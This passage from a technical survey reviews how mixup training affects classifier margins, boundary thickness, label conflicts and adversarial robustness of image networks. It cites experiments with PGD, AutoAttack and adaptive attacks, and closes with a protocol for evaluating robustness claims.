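The gain in accuracy is also tiny where the difference in sample numbers is largest. At $\kappa = 1$, the error rate on new samples is 10.3% for $w = (1, 1)$ and 5.7% for the best direction. At $\kappa = 10$, the rates are about 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 10 million.

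The experiments agree with the theory. Oh and Yun trained linear classifiers on 500 different training sets of 500 samples each. At $\kappa = 0.5$, plain training and mixup both found the best direction. At $\kappa = 2$, plain training missed it and mixup came very close. A version of mixup that takes each coordinate from one sample or the other, as CutMix does with pixels, missed it at both values of $\kappa$. They proved that such masking can shift the direction that training approaches, so more samples don't help. They add that this may not apply to photographs, where the shift may be small or even useful.

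They also measured VGG-19 and ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that a PGD attack needed larger changes to cross the boundary after mixup than after plain training, with CutMix in between. This is the most direct evidence here that mixup increases the input margin of image networks. However, a single gradient attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, and gradient masking may have inflated that bound for mixup.

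### How averaged labels can narrow the margin

Mixup can give a smaller margin than plain training even when no other real sample lies between the two being mixed. *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with three samples, one per class, at $(-5, 5)$, $(5, 5)$ and $(-5, -5)$. The widest possible margin is 5, with a vertical boundary between the first two classes and a horizontal one between the first and the third. The classifier is linear and has no biases, so each logit is a weighted sum of the two coordinates.

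The second and third samples are at opposite corners of a square, and their midpoint is the origin. Every logit is zero there, so the classifier gives each class a probability of 1/3 whatever its weights, and cannot match the mixed label of (0, 1/2, 1/2). Along the rest of this diagonal, the label changes slowly from one class to the other, which favours small weights for these two classes. The first class keeps a steeper logit, so the boundaries move away from its sample towards the other two.

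Sohn and colleagues plot a much smaller margin for mixup than for plain training. Minimising the average mixup loss numerically at α = 1 gives a smaller reduction in margin, with the boundary 4.7 from the second and third samples. Details of the training may explain the difference. Their explanation also treats the first class's probability as zero along the whole diagonal, which a classifier without biases can't achieve near the origin.

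Adding biases doesn't restore the margin. The loss is then symmetric in the three samples, and each pair of classes ties exactly at the midpoint between their samples. But the boundary between the first two classes crosses the midpoint $(0, 5)$ at a slant and comes within 4.47 of both samples. Mixing determines where the boundary crosses the line between two samples, but here it produces the wrong angle.

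The remedy is to make the label change more abruptly. Instead of giving the first image of a pair a share of λ, logistic labelling gives it a share of

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-40(\lambda - 1/2)}}$$

in this example. An even mix still has an even label, but at λ = 0.6 the share is 0.98. Away from the origin, these are practically the probabilities that the classifier with the widest margin assigns to the mixes on the diagonal. In the plots, training with logistic labels reaches that classifier.

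A second example from the same paper has two positive samples at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and several negative ones at $(-1, 0)$. The boundary must pass through the origin, and the length of the weight vector is fixed at 25. The widest possible margin is 0.71. The angles that Sohn and colleagues report give a margin of 0.64 with plain training and 0.59 with mixup. Because the weight vector's length is fixed, the classifier can make its predictions on mixes of $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ less extreme only by tilting the boundary towards these samples.

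These examples don't contradict the other theorems. Chidambaram and colleagues' ideal classifier can match the average label at every point, which a linear classifier can't. Their result for linear classifiers requires a boundary equally far from all samples. In the second example, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ keep mixup from settling on that boundary only because the weights are held at a length far too large for soft labels. Oh and Yun average over two symmetric clouds, where the slopes that fit soft labels best don't turn the boundary. They also compare mixup's boundary with the most accurate one rather than the one with the widest margin.

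GenLabel, the paper's method, extends logistic labels to other data. It fits a probability density, such as a Gaussian, to each class and labels each mix according to how likely each class is at that point. For two equally wide Gaussian classes, this label is logistic. If the fitted densities are unreliable, GenLabel can blend its label with the usual mixup label.

Changing the labels helps only modestly on real data. Sohn and colleagues trained logistic regression on 160 small datasets from OpenML, a public collection, each with at most 20 input values per example. After they removed mixes that landed near another class, logistic labels gave higher accuracy than averaged ones on 87 datasets, the same on 23 and lower on 50. They then tested GenLabel on the 109 datasets that the densities fitted well. Its accuracy was more than half a percentage point higher than mixup's on 59.6% of them and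 lower by as much on 23.0%. Compared with plain training, it did better on 37.6% and worse on 31.2%. GenLabel therefore repairs much of the harm that mixup does on small tables of data, but often has little advantage over not mixing.

### A gentler slope at the same boundary

Mixing can also change how steeply the predictions change across the boundary while leaving the boundary where it is. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, give a small example with only two input values. Of four samples at $x = -1$, one is positive, and of four samples at $x = 1$, three are positive. A logistic classifier predicts a positive label with probability

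$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + wx)}}$$

Plain training matches the two rates exactly, with $b = 0$ and $w = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$. Mixing samples from the two positions at α = 1 produces inputs $u$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, with an average label of $1/2 + u/4$. The classifier's predictions are above this line for $0 < u < 1$ and below it for $-1 < u < 0$. At $u = 0.5$, for example, the classifier predicts 0.634, while the average label is 0.625. The gradient of the mixup loss therefore reduces $w$. Because the data are symmetric, $b$ stays at zero and the boundary at $x = 0$.

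The new slope is about 1.087, only 1% lower. Noisy labels already limit the slope in plain training, so mixing changes it little. If all the samples at −1 were negative and all those at 1 positive, plain training would increase $w$ without limit, whereas mixup would stop at about 3.55. Both would again put the boundary at zero. Mixup's effect also depends on the loss. Hanselle and colleagues proved that it doesn't change the solution for a linear classifier with a bias and a squared loss.

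Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, introduced a measure that captures this slope. Take two points, $x_r$ and $x_s$, that the network assigns to classes $i$ and $j$, and walk along the straight line between them. Let $g$ be the probability of class $i$ minus that of class $j$. The boundary thickness is the length of the stretch on which $g$ lies between two chosen limits $a$ and $b$, averaged over many pairs:

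$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{a < g(x(t)) < b\}\, dt\right]$$

Here $x(t)$ moves from one point to the other as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 inside the limits and 0 outside them. In the experiments, $x_r$ is a training image, $x_s$ is an adversarial version of it, and the limits are 0 and 0.75, so the measurement starts at the boundary and ends where the network favours class $i$ by 75 percentage points.

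For a two-class linear classifier, these limits give a thickness of $\ln 7/\|w\|$, or about $1.95/\|w\|$. The earlier classifier with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$ has a thickness of 0.39. Doubling $w$ and $b$ halves the thickness to 0.19 without moving the boundary. If the limits are instead 0 and 1 and $x_s$ is the boundary point nearest $x_r$, the thickness equals the input margin of $x_r$, which is its distance to the boundary.

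Yang and colleagues proved that a two-class network which fits every mixed label exactly has the thickest possible boundary in a worst-case sense. On the line between two samples of different classes, $g$ has to go from −1 to 1. If this range is divided into four equal bands, at least one band must take up a quarter of the line or less, so the smallest share can't exceed a quarter. Exact mixup predictions reach this maximum because they change at a constant rate, which gives each band exactly a quarter of the line.

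The theorem requires a perfect fit, which may be impossible if lines with different labels cross. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether an approximate fit has the same property. The optimum also isn't unique, because predictions that swing back and forth between the classes can cover the same total length in every band. A network that predicts this way would have several boundaries on the line, some close to the samples.

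In experiments on CIFAR-10, mixup gave the thickest boundaries, followed by plain training with weight decay and then plain training without it. The order was the same for several residual networks, VGGs and a DenseNet. Accuracy on images with noise, blur and other non-adversarial damage followed the same order. Boundaries became thinner each time the learning rate dropped, at epochs 100 and 150.

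Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy, and thickness distinguished them better than an estimate of the average margin did. But this is a correlation across training settings. Dividing all the logits by a constant after training also thickens the boundary without changing any predicted class, so thickness alone can't make a network robust.

Noisy mixup is meant to thicken the boundary further. It sometimes replaces one of the images in a pair with pure noise and labels the noise as an extra class. The table compares mixup and noisy mixup on a ResNet-18. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and the transfer attack used images altered to fool a different network.

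| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Damaged images | Transfer attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 1.5% |

The PGD column shows that a boundary's thickness is a poor indicator of its distance from the images. Ordinary mixup thickened the CIFAR-10 network's boundary, but the boundary was still within 8/255 of nearly every test image. Noisy mixup clearly improved results on damaged CIFAR-10 images, but on CIFAR-100 clean accuracy was 6 points lower and there was hardly any protection against PGD.

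### When a mix lands on another class

Mixup can misplace the boundary more directly when labels conflict. In the smallest example, from Chidambaram and colleagues, three samples lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1. The average of the two A samples is 1, so mixup creates a sample labelled A at the same point as the real B sample.

If mixup used only midpoints and drew all nine ordered pairs equally often, three of them would land on 1: two that mix the A samples at 0 and 2, and one that mixes the B sample with itself. The average label at 1 would be two-thirds A, so the best prediction there would be A, even though the sample at 1 is B. With a smaller α, the mixes of 0 and 2 spread out along the line, and few of them land near 1.

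A trained network behaves in much the same way. The table shows the class A probability that a two-layer network with 512 hidden units assigned to each sample after mixup training.

| α | Sample at 0 (A) | Sample at 1 (B) | Sample at 2 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

At α = 32 and above, the network misclassifies the sample at 1, even though plain training fits all three samples easily. Chidambaram and colleagues also built similar datasets on which mixup fails at α = 1, so a moderate α isn't always safe.

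In theory, a classifier could predict class B at exactly 1 and class A immediately beside it. For any finite dataset, the ideal mixup classifier classifies every original sample correctly, with such jumps where necessary. Real networks are continuous, so they can't jump like this. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that no jumps are needed at the training samples if no sample lies on a line between two samples of other classes.

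The problem occurs in real data with few input values. Iris (OpenML dataset 61) contains measurements of three species of flower, one of which is intermediate in size. Mixing flowers of the largest and smallest species therefore tends to produce measurements typical of the intermediate one. In tests by Sohn and colleagues, logistic regression reached 95.56% accuracy with plain training and 88.00% with mixup.

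AdaMixUp, which Guo, Mao and Zhang proposed in 2019, tries to avoid such mixes by learning, along with the classifier, a mixing policy that keeps mixes away from the regions real samples occupy. On Iris, it reached 92.44%, recovering part of the loss, while GenLabel reached 96.44%. Across the 109 datasets, GenLabel beat AdaMixUp by more than half a point on 46.8% and lost by more than half a point on 27.5%. Sohn and colleagues argue that relabelling a conflicting mix is better than avoiding it because the mix still provides a useful training point, but this depends on the fitted densities being accurate.

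### Checking a dataset for label conflict

The simplest check finds the real sample nearest to each mix and flags the mix as suspect if that sample's class differs from the classes of both samples that were mixed. Sohn and colleagues applied this test to 38 OpenML datasets with more than two classes and dropped the suspect mixes from training. Accuracy rose by more than 1 point on 24 datasets and changed by less than 1 point on the other 14. A two-class problem has no third class, so there the test should include mixes of two samples from the same class. Otherwise it would miss the three-sample example.

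The nearest-sample test is unreliable for images because every mix has a nearest neighbour, however far away. A blend of a cat and a dog may be closest to a fox without looking like one. Measuring the distance itself avoids this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues generated one epoch of mixes at α = 1,024 from a fifth of each training set and calculated the smallest distance from any mix to a real image of a class not in that mix.

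| Compared with | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 11.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| Test images | 11.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |

Deep networks can change their predictions over much shorter distances than these, so a network could give the mix and the real image different labels. Consistent with this, ResNet-18 networks trained with mixup at α = 1,024 classified the original training images almost as accurately as networks trained without it, within 1 percentage point on all three datasets. Guo and colleagues had suggested that conflicts explain why mixup does worse on these datasets at high α. The measurements make that unlikely, although they cover one epoch of mixes from a sample of the data.

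A third check, which needs no distances, is to train the same network with and without mixup and compare the errors on the unmixed training samples, class by class. If mixup raises the error mainly for one class, and that class's samples lie between those of other classes, label conflict is the likely cause. A rise across all classes suggests underfitting instead.

If a dataset has conflicts, a smaller α is the easiest remedy. Dropping suspect mixes takes more work but doesn't weaken the mixing elsewhere. In the three-sample example, mixing only samples of different classes is enough, since the only harmful mixes combine the two A samples. With three or more classes, this rule can cause more conflicts, because a larger share of the mixes then combines two classes with a third between them.

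## Testing mixup-trained classifiers under attack

Networks trained with mixup resist single-step attacks better than networks with standard training, but 20-step attacks fool both on nearly every image. Mixup is more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it recovers much of the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training loses, though longer attacks show that it also reduces robustness somewhat.

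### The original claim

Zhang and colleagues presented resistance to adversarial examples as one of mixup's benefits. They attacked ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet with FGSM and ten steps of IFGSM, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. For the black-box tests, they altered images to fool one network trained without mixup, then tested a second such network and the mixup network on those images.

| Attack | Plain training | Mixup |
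|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| IFGSM, white-box | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| FGSM, black-box | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| IFGSM, black-box | 42.7% | 59.1% |

They called the mixup network 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM, which is the ratio of the two accuracies in the first row. They also acknowledged that neither network withstood white-box IFGSM. Under that attack, the mixup network had the true class among its top five guesses 4.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the network trained without mixup.

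An accuracy of 0.4% means that the boundary is within 4/255 of almost every image the mixup network classifies correctly. The gain under FGSM therefore can't come from a boundary that is farther from the images than the attack can move them. The black-box tests probably favoured the mixup network, because the altered images came from a network trained in the same way as the network it was compared with.

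Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain to smaller gradients. Mixup discourages steep changes in the loss along the lines between training images, and they measured smaller gradients at points on those lines. But an attack can move an image off those lines in any direction.

### Mixup as directional adversarial training

Adversarial training moves a sample and keeps its label. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, proved that mixup does the same on average. For a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph, the loss is 0.7 times the loss for the label "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for "dog". Over many batches, this has the same effect as labelling the blend "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" the other 30%. When the label is "cat", the blend is a cat photograph that has moved 30% of the way to the dog and kept its label, and when the label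 is "dog", it is a dog photograph that has moved 70% of the way to the cat and kept its label.

If $p(\lambda)$ is the density of the mixing weight, the share of itself that a moved sample retains has the density

$$p'(\lambda) = \lambda\,\big(p(\lambda) + p(1-\lambda)\big)$$

At α = 1, the density of λ is $2\lambda$. A sample then moves a third of the way to its partner on average, and in a quarter of cases it passes the midpoint but keeps its label. For general α, the average move is $\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$ of the way, which is one seventh at α = 0.2.

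The name "directional adversarial training" overstates what the method does. PGD searches for a direction in which the loss rises quickly, whereas mixup moves each sample towards another one picked at random. The boundary is close in only a few directions, and a line to a random sample can easily miss them.

Archambault and colleagues also extended the result to other labels. In untied mixup, the first image's share of the label can be any function of λ, such as the logistic function used by Sohn and colleagues. Every scheme that moves samples towards each other and keeps their labels is equivalent to some version of untied mixup.

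### A bound on the loss under small attacks

*How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020), by a different team from the one that invented mixup, uses the same rewriting to relate mixup's loss to the loss under attack. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, and the network computes one score $f(x)$, which is positive when the network favours class 1. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1. The first derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score is then $p - y$, and the second is $p(1-p)$.

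Now move the sample $x$ a fraction $t$ of the way to another training sample $r$ and keep its label. To second order in $t$, the loss becomes

$$\ell(x) + t\,(p-y)\,\nabla f^\top (r-x) + \frac{t^2}{2}\Big[p(1-p)\big(\nabla f^\top (r-x)\big)^2 + (p-y)\,(r-x)^\top \nabla^2 f\,(r-x)\Big]$$

Averaging over $r$ and $t$ gives the loss of plain training plus three extra terms:

- The first depends on the slope of the score along the line from the sample to the average of the training data.
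- The second penalises steep scores along the lines to other samples, most strongly where the network is unsure of the class.
- The third depends on the curvature of the score and can be positive or negative.

The loss under the worst $l_2$ change of size $\varepsilon$ has a similar expansion. If the score has no curvature around the sample, it is

$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,|p-y|\,\|\nabla f\|_2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2$$

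Two assumptions make the expansions comparable. One is that the training data average to zero, so that $r - x$ averages to $-x$. The other is that $f(x) = \nabla f^\top x$ and the curvature is zero, which holds almost everywhere for networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no biases. For a correctly classified sample, the first mixup term is then $\bar t\,|p-y|\,|f(x)|$, where $\bar t = \alpha/(2\alpha+1)$ is the average move. The second is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar t^2 p(1-p) f(x)^2$. These match the terms of the attack expansion when

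$$\varepsilon = \bar t\;\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

The expanded mixup loss is therefore at least as large as the expanded loss under an attack of this size, so when it is low, the expanded loss under attack is low too. Zhang, Deng and colleagues write the attack size in terms of the angle between the gradient and the input. They also use a single lower limit on the length of all inputs, which can make the size even smaller.

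The fraction in the formula is the linearised distance from the sample to the boundary. At α = 1, the bound therefore covers changes of up to a third of that distance, and no α raises this above half. In the linear approximation, none of these changes can alter the predicted class. If the boundary is 0.1 away, the bound at α = 1 covers $l_2$ changes of up to 0.033. For a CIFAR-10 image, this guarantees coverage of changes only up to about 0.15/255 per pixel. The usual attack of 8/255 is about 50 times larger.

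Nor does the bound itself reward a more distant boundary. Substituting $\varepsilon$ into the attack expansion cancels the gradient and leaves only the score:

$$\ell(x) + \bar t\,|p-y|\,|f(x)| + \frac{\bar t^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,f(x)^2$$

Halving the gradient at the same score would double the linearised distance without changing this value. The rest of mixup's second term constrains the gradient somewhat, but mainly in directions in which the training images vary a lot, so an attack can use the other directions.

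The theorem also compares two expansions rather than the losses themselves. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked the mixup expansion on the two-moons dataset, where it stayed close to the real loss for logistic regression and a small network. Image networks usually have biases and batch normalisation, and the slope of their scores can change within a short distance of an image. The expansion describes the slope at the image, which is all that FGSM uses, but it leaves out nearby changes in slope that PGD can exploit. Zhang, Deng and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to small attacks, mostly with a single step, and leave PGD to future work.

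### What happens with more steps

*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) makes the comparison that the theory leaves open. The table shows the accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. Manifold mixup is a variant that mixes the values at a randomly chosen layer instead of always mixing the images.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
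|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0% |
| Mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 7.25% | 0.73% |
| Manifold mixup | 96.85% | 61.59% | 10.23% | 1.66% |
| Adversarial training | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| Adversarial training with mixup | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |

Mixup has the highest accuracy in the table under FGSM, 9 points ahead of adversarial training, but it falls 44 points behind adversarial training under 20 steps of PGD. On SVHN, under the same attack, mixup's accuracy was 1.2%, slightly below the 1.4% of plain training, while manifold mixup reached 5.2%.

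These results are compatible with Oh and Yun's finding that PGD needs larger changes to fool a network trained with mixup. The boundary may be farther from the images than it was without mixup but still within 8/255 of nearly all of them.

FGSM can even rank methods in the wrong order. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) combines two images by fitting together their most visually important regions. On CIFAR-100, a wide residual network trained this way reached 84.1% clean accuracy, compared with 81.7% for mixup and 78.9% for plain training. Under FGSM at 8/255, it was about as accurate as the plainly trained network (36.3% and 36.1%). Mixup reached 43.4% and CutMix only 20.7%, although both had improved clean accuracy.

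Kim and colleagues then added adversarial changes to a tenth of the images, which raised accuracy under FGSM to 52.8%. Accuracy under seven-step PGD was 9.8%. When they stopped scaling the changes down by a random factor, accuracy rose by another 4 points under FGSM but fell by 1 point under PGD.

### Adding mixup to adversarial training

The last row of the CIFAR-10 table is for interpolated adversarial training, the method Lamb and colleagues propose. Each update averages two losses, one from ordinary mixup on the original images and one from mixup on the same images after seven steps of PGD. Their standard adversarial training also uses both original and altered images, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of mixing.

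On CIFAR-10, mixup cut the error on unaltered images from 12.3% to 6.5% and left accuracy under 20-step PGD unchanged. On SVHN, it raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 points but lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.5% to 41.6%. With manifold mixup, accuracy under PGD on SVHN was 47.2%.

They also varied the attack on a ResNet-18, and again whether mixup helped depended on the attack's strength. With changes of up to 5/255, the network trained with mixup was 1 point more accurate than the one without after five steps, but 1.7 points less accurate after 1,000. At 20 steps, it was 3.5 points more accurate for changes of 1/255 and 3.8 points less accurate for changes of 10/255. The mixup network was more accurate without an attack, but its accuracy fell faster as the attack grew stronger.

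In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) suspected that 20 steps at 8/255 had been too few and repeated the test with their own implementation. They ran PGD for 10 and 100 steps from five random starting points, and for 1,000 steps from two. Their own method, listed as "adaptive sizes", gives each training image its own attack size and adjusts it during training, much as increasing-margin training does.

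| Network and training | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.20% | 43.79% | 42.30% | 42.36% |
| ResNet-18, with mixup | 89.47% | 42.60% | 38.42% | 38.49% |
| ResNet-18, adaptive sizes | 87.26% | 43.08% | 41.16% | 41.16% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 86.85% | 46.86% | 44.82% | 44.84% |
| Wide ResNet, with mixup | 92.57% | 45.01% | 36.60% | 36.44% |
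| Wide ResNet, adaptive sizes | 90.67% | 48.53% | 46.50% | 46.54% |

Mixup seems to lower robustness by less than 2 points against 10-step PGD, but with 1,000 steps the drop is 3.9 points on the ResNet-18 and 8.4 on the wide network. It raises clean accuracy by about 6 points on each. The extra steps barely lower the robustness of models trained with standard adversarial training, so mixup seems to make the boundary harder for PGD to find without moving it correspondingly farther from the samples, which is a mild form of gradient masking.

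The two papers disagree less than it seems. Lamb and colleagues ran the 1,000-step attack only on the smaller network at the smaller attack size, where they also found a small loss. The retest covers mixup but not manifold mixup, which held up better in the original experiments. Adaptive sizes worked better on the wide network, where they raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and accuracy under the longest attack by 1.7 points.

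The loss didn't show up when the images were altered to fool a separately trained copy of the network. On the wide network, accuracy under this transfer attack was 63.6% with mixup and 62.8% without it.

### Mixing at test time

Pang, Xu and Zhu proposed mixup inference in 2020, which mixes images at test time as well as during training. It blends each input separately with 15 random images that the network assigns to other classes, giving the input a weight of 0.6, and averages the resulting logits. Blending shrinks any adversarial change to 60% of its size, and the researchers hoped that moving so far from the original input would also disrupt its effect on the network.

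The strongest version used a CIFAR-10 network trained with interpolated adversarial training, which had 42.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255 without mixup inference. The original paper reported that mixup inference gave 63.4% accuracy under attacks that ignored the mixing and about 57% under attacks meant to account for it.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reran the evaluation with an attack that included the whole mixing step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, reducing the claimed gain from more than 14 points to 1.4. They expected more repetitions of the attack to reduce the gain further.

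### Attacking the blend itself

Interpolated adversarial training alters each image separately and then mixes them, so the network may still do well on the blend. In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) use PGD to adjust both images and the mixing weight to make the network's prediction for the blend as bad as possible, while keeping each image within 8/255 of its original.

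They compared this joint search with two simpler orders on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. None of the three versions includes a separate loss on unaltered images.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix, then attack the blend | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Attack each image, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
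| Joint search | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

The joint search gains 4.2 points under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy. Attacking the blend after mixing scores 2 points higher than adversarial training under PGD and slightly lower under AutoAttack. Bunk and colleagues used a faster mode of AutoAttack for this table, but the full version gave almost the same result for the joint search, 48.6%. AutoAttack's gradient-free Square attack rarely succeeded where its other three attacks had failed, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the difference between the PGD and AutoAttack results.

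On a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.7 points, from 52.0% to 52.6% (the mismatch is due to rounding), and clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the joint search raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 24.9% to 29.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 56.7% to 52.0%. DyART made a similar gain under AutoAttack with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so moving the boundary directly seems to give a better trade-off, though the networks and training recipes differed.

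In the third row of the table, mixing the altered images did not improve clean accuracy. The improvement that Lamb and colleagues found with interpolated adversarial training may therefore come mostly from the half of the loss that applies ordinary mixup to the original images.

### A protocol for checking a robustness claim

The following steps apply to mixup and most other training methods. They assume a limit on how much the attack can change each pixel, but the same approach works for limits defined by other norms.

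1. **Train the right comparisons.** Use the same architecture and data for the method under test, plain training and adversarial training. Choose the settings and the final checkpoint of each on validation images, and keep the test images for the end.

2. **Attack at several sizes.** Use sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 to catch small movements of the boundary. Then try 128/255. A change that large can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and any higher accuracy proves that the attack is failing. In the tests of Lamb and colleagues, PGD fooled the adversarially trained networks on every image at 50/255, with or without mixup.

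3. **Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.** Run PGD for 10, 100 and 1,000 steps from at least five random starting points, and count an image as robust only if it survives every run. In the retest by Balaji and colleagues, the wide network with mixup lost more than 8 points between 10 and 100 steps and almost nothing after that.

4. **Look for gradient masking.** At the same size, PGD should fool the network on more images than FGSM does, and on more than images altered to fool another network. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably misleading it. Passing these checks is weak evidence of robustness, because interpolated adversarial training passed both and still lost accuracy in the retest.

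5. **Run the standard version of AutoAttack.** Report the result of each component as well as the total. If Square succeeds on many images where the gradient-based attacks fail, masking is again the likely cause.

6. **Attack the complete system.** If the classifier mixes, filters or randomises its inputs at test time, the attack has to include that step. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, although nearly every original paper had already tried an attack adapted to its defence. They advise starting with the simplest attack on the whole system and adding complications only if it fails. They also argue that no automatic tool can replace this work.

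7. **Compare at equal clean accuracy.** Adversarial training with a smaller attack size also gives higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every size from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotted the two accuracies against each other. A new method is an improvement only if it lies above that curve. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points from the choice of images alone, so a gain of less than a point needs several training runs to support it.

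## Judging the effect on test accuracy

Mixup usually raises accuracy on unaltered test images by one or two percentage points. The margin penalty of Elsayed and colleagues made no difference on full, correctly labelled datasets, but it helped when there were few training samples or many wrong labels.

### Whether a wider margin should help

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017 that a wide logit margin limits a network's error on new samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for every margin $\gamma$ at once,

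$$\text{error on new samples} \;\le\; \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\left(\frac{B\,R\,\ln W}{\gamma\sqrt{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the $n$ training samples with a logit margin of at most $\gamma$, $B$ is the typical length of an input, and $W$ is the width of the widest layer. The spectral complexity $R$ is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input, corrected for the size of the weights. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms.

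So a network with wide logit margins should do nearly as well on new samples as on its training samples, provided its layers don't stretch their inputs too much. Doubling $\gamma$ at the same $R$ reduces the first term in the brackets as much as collecting four times as many samples. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 doesn't lower the bound, because $\gamma$ and $R$ both grow tenfold. For large image networks, though, the bound usually exceeds 100%, so it can't predict their error rates.

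For the input margin, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a related result. They consider a finite set $\mathcal F$ of two-class classifiers, each with an average input margin above $S$. Under some conditions on the data, the error on new samples exceeds the training error by at most

$$K \max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\; \frac{1}{S}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln|\mathcal F|}{nd}},\; 2e^{-dS^2/8c}\right\} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

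where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $K$ is a constant and $c$ is smaller for more tightly concentrated data. The logarithm of the number of classifiers is roughly the number of parameters in the network. In the middle term, doubling the average margin therefore makes up for four times as many parameters.

A second result applies when label noise makes some error on new samples unavoidable. A network that fits its training samples must then have a small average margin, unless it has on the order of $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million, but the required number would be lower if real images vary in fewer dimensions than they have pixel values.

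In experiments on CIFAR-10, wider fully connected networks had both larger average margins and higher test accuracy. But width may have caused both, so we can't tell from the correlation whether a penalty that widens the margin would also raise accuracy. The networks also reached only around 50% test accuracy.

Other evidence suggests that moving the boundary away from the training samples doesn't necessarily improve test accuracy. Mickisch and colleagues saw the boundary move closer to the images while test error was still falling, and adversarial training moves the boundary away but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

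Mouton, Theunissen and Davel offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023). They found that ordinary input margins are generally poor predictors of a network's performance on new data, but that margins predict it well if the search for the boundary is limited to directions in which the training data vary a lot. The nearest boundary point may well lie in a direction in which real images hardly differ. Moving it away would then protect against attacks but affect few ordinary test images.

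### Full, correctly labelled datasets

When training on the full datasets, Elsayed and colleagues measured the same accuracy with their margin penalty as with cross-entropy: 99.4% on MNIST, about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. There was plenty of room for improvement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though almost none on MNIST.

Mixup did better. Zhang and colleagues used it to reduce the test error of PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the error fell from 3.8% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.4% to 17.5% on CIFAR-100.

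The weight decay in these tests favoured mixup. In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, mixup's advantage on the 18-layer network fell from 1.3 points to 0.9 when plain training used the stronger weight decay that works better for it.

On ImageNet, the gain depended on the length of training. The table shows the error rates.

| Network | Plain, 90 epochs | Mixup, 90 epochs | Plain, 200 epochs | Mixup, 200 epochs |
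|---|---|---|---|---|
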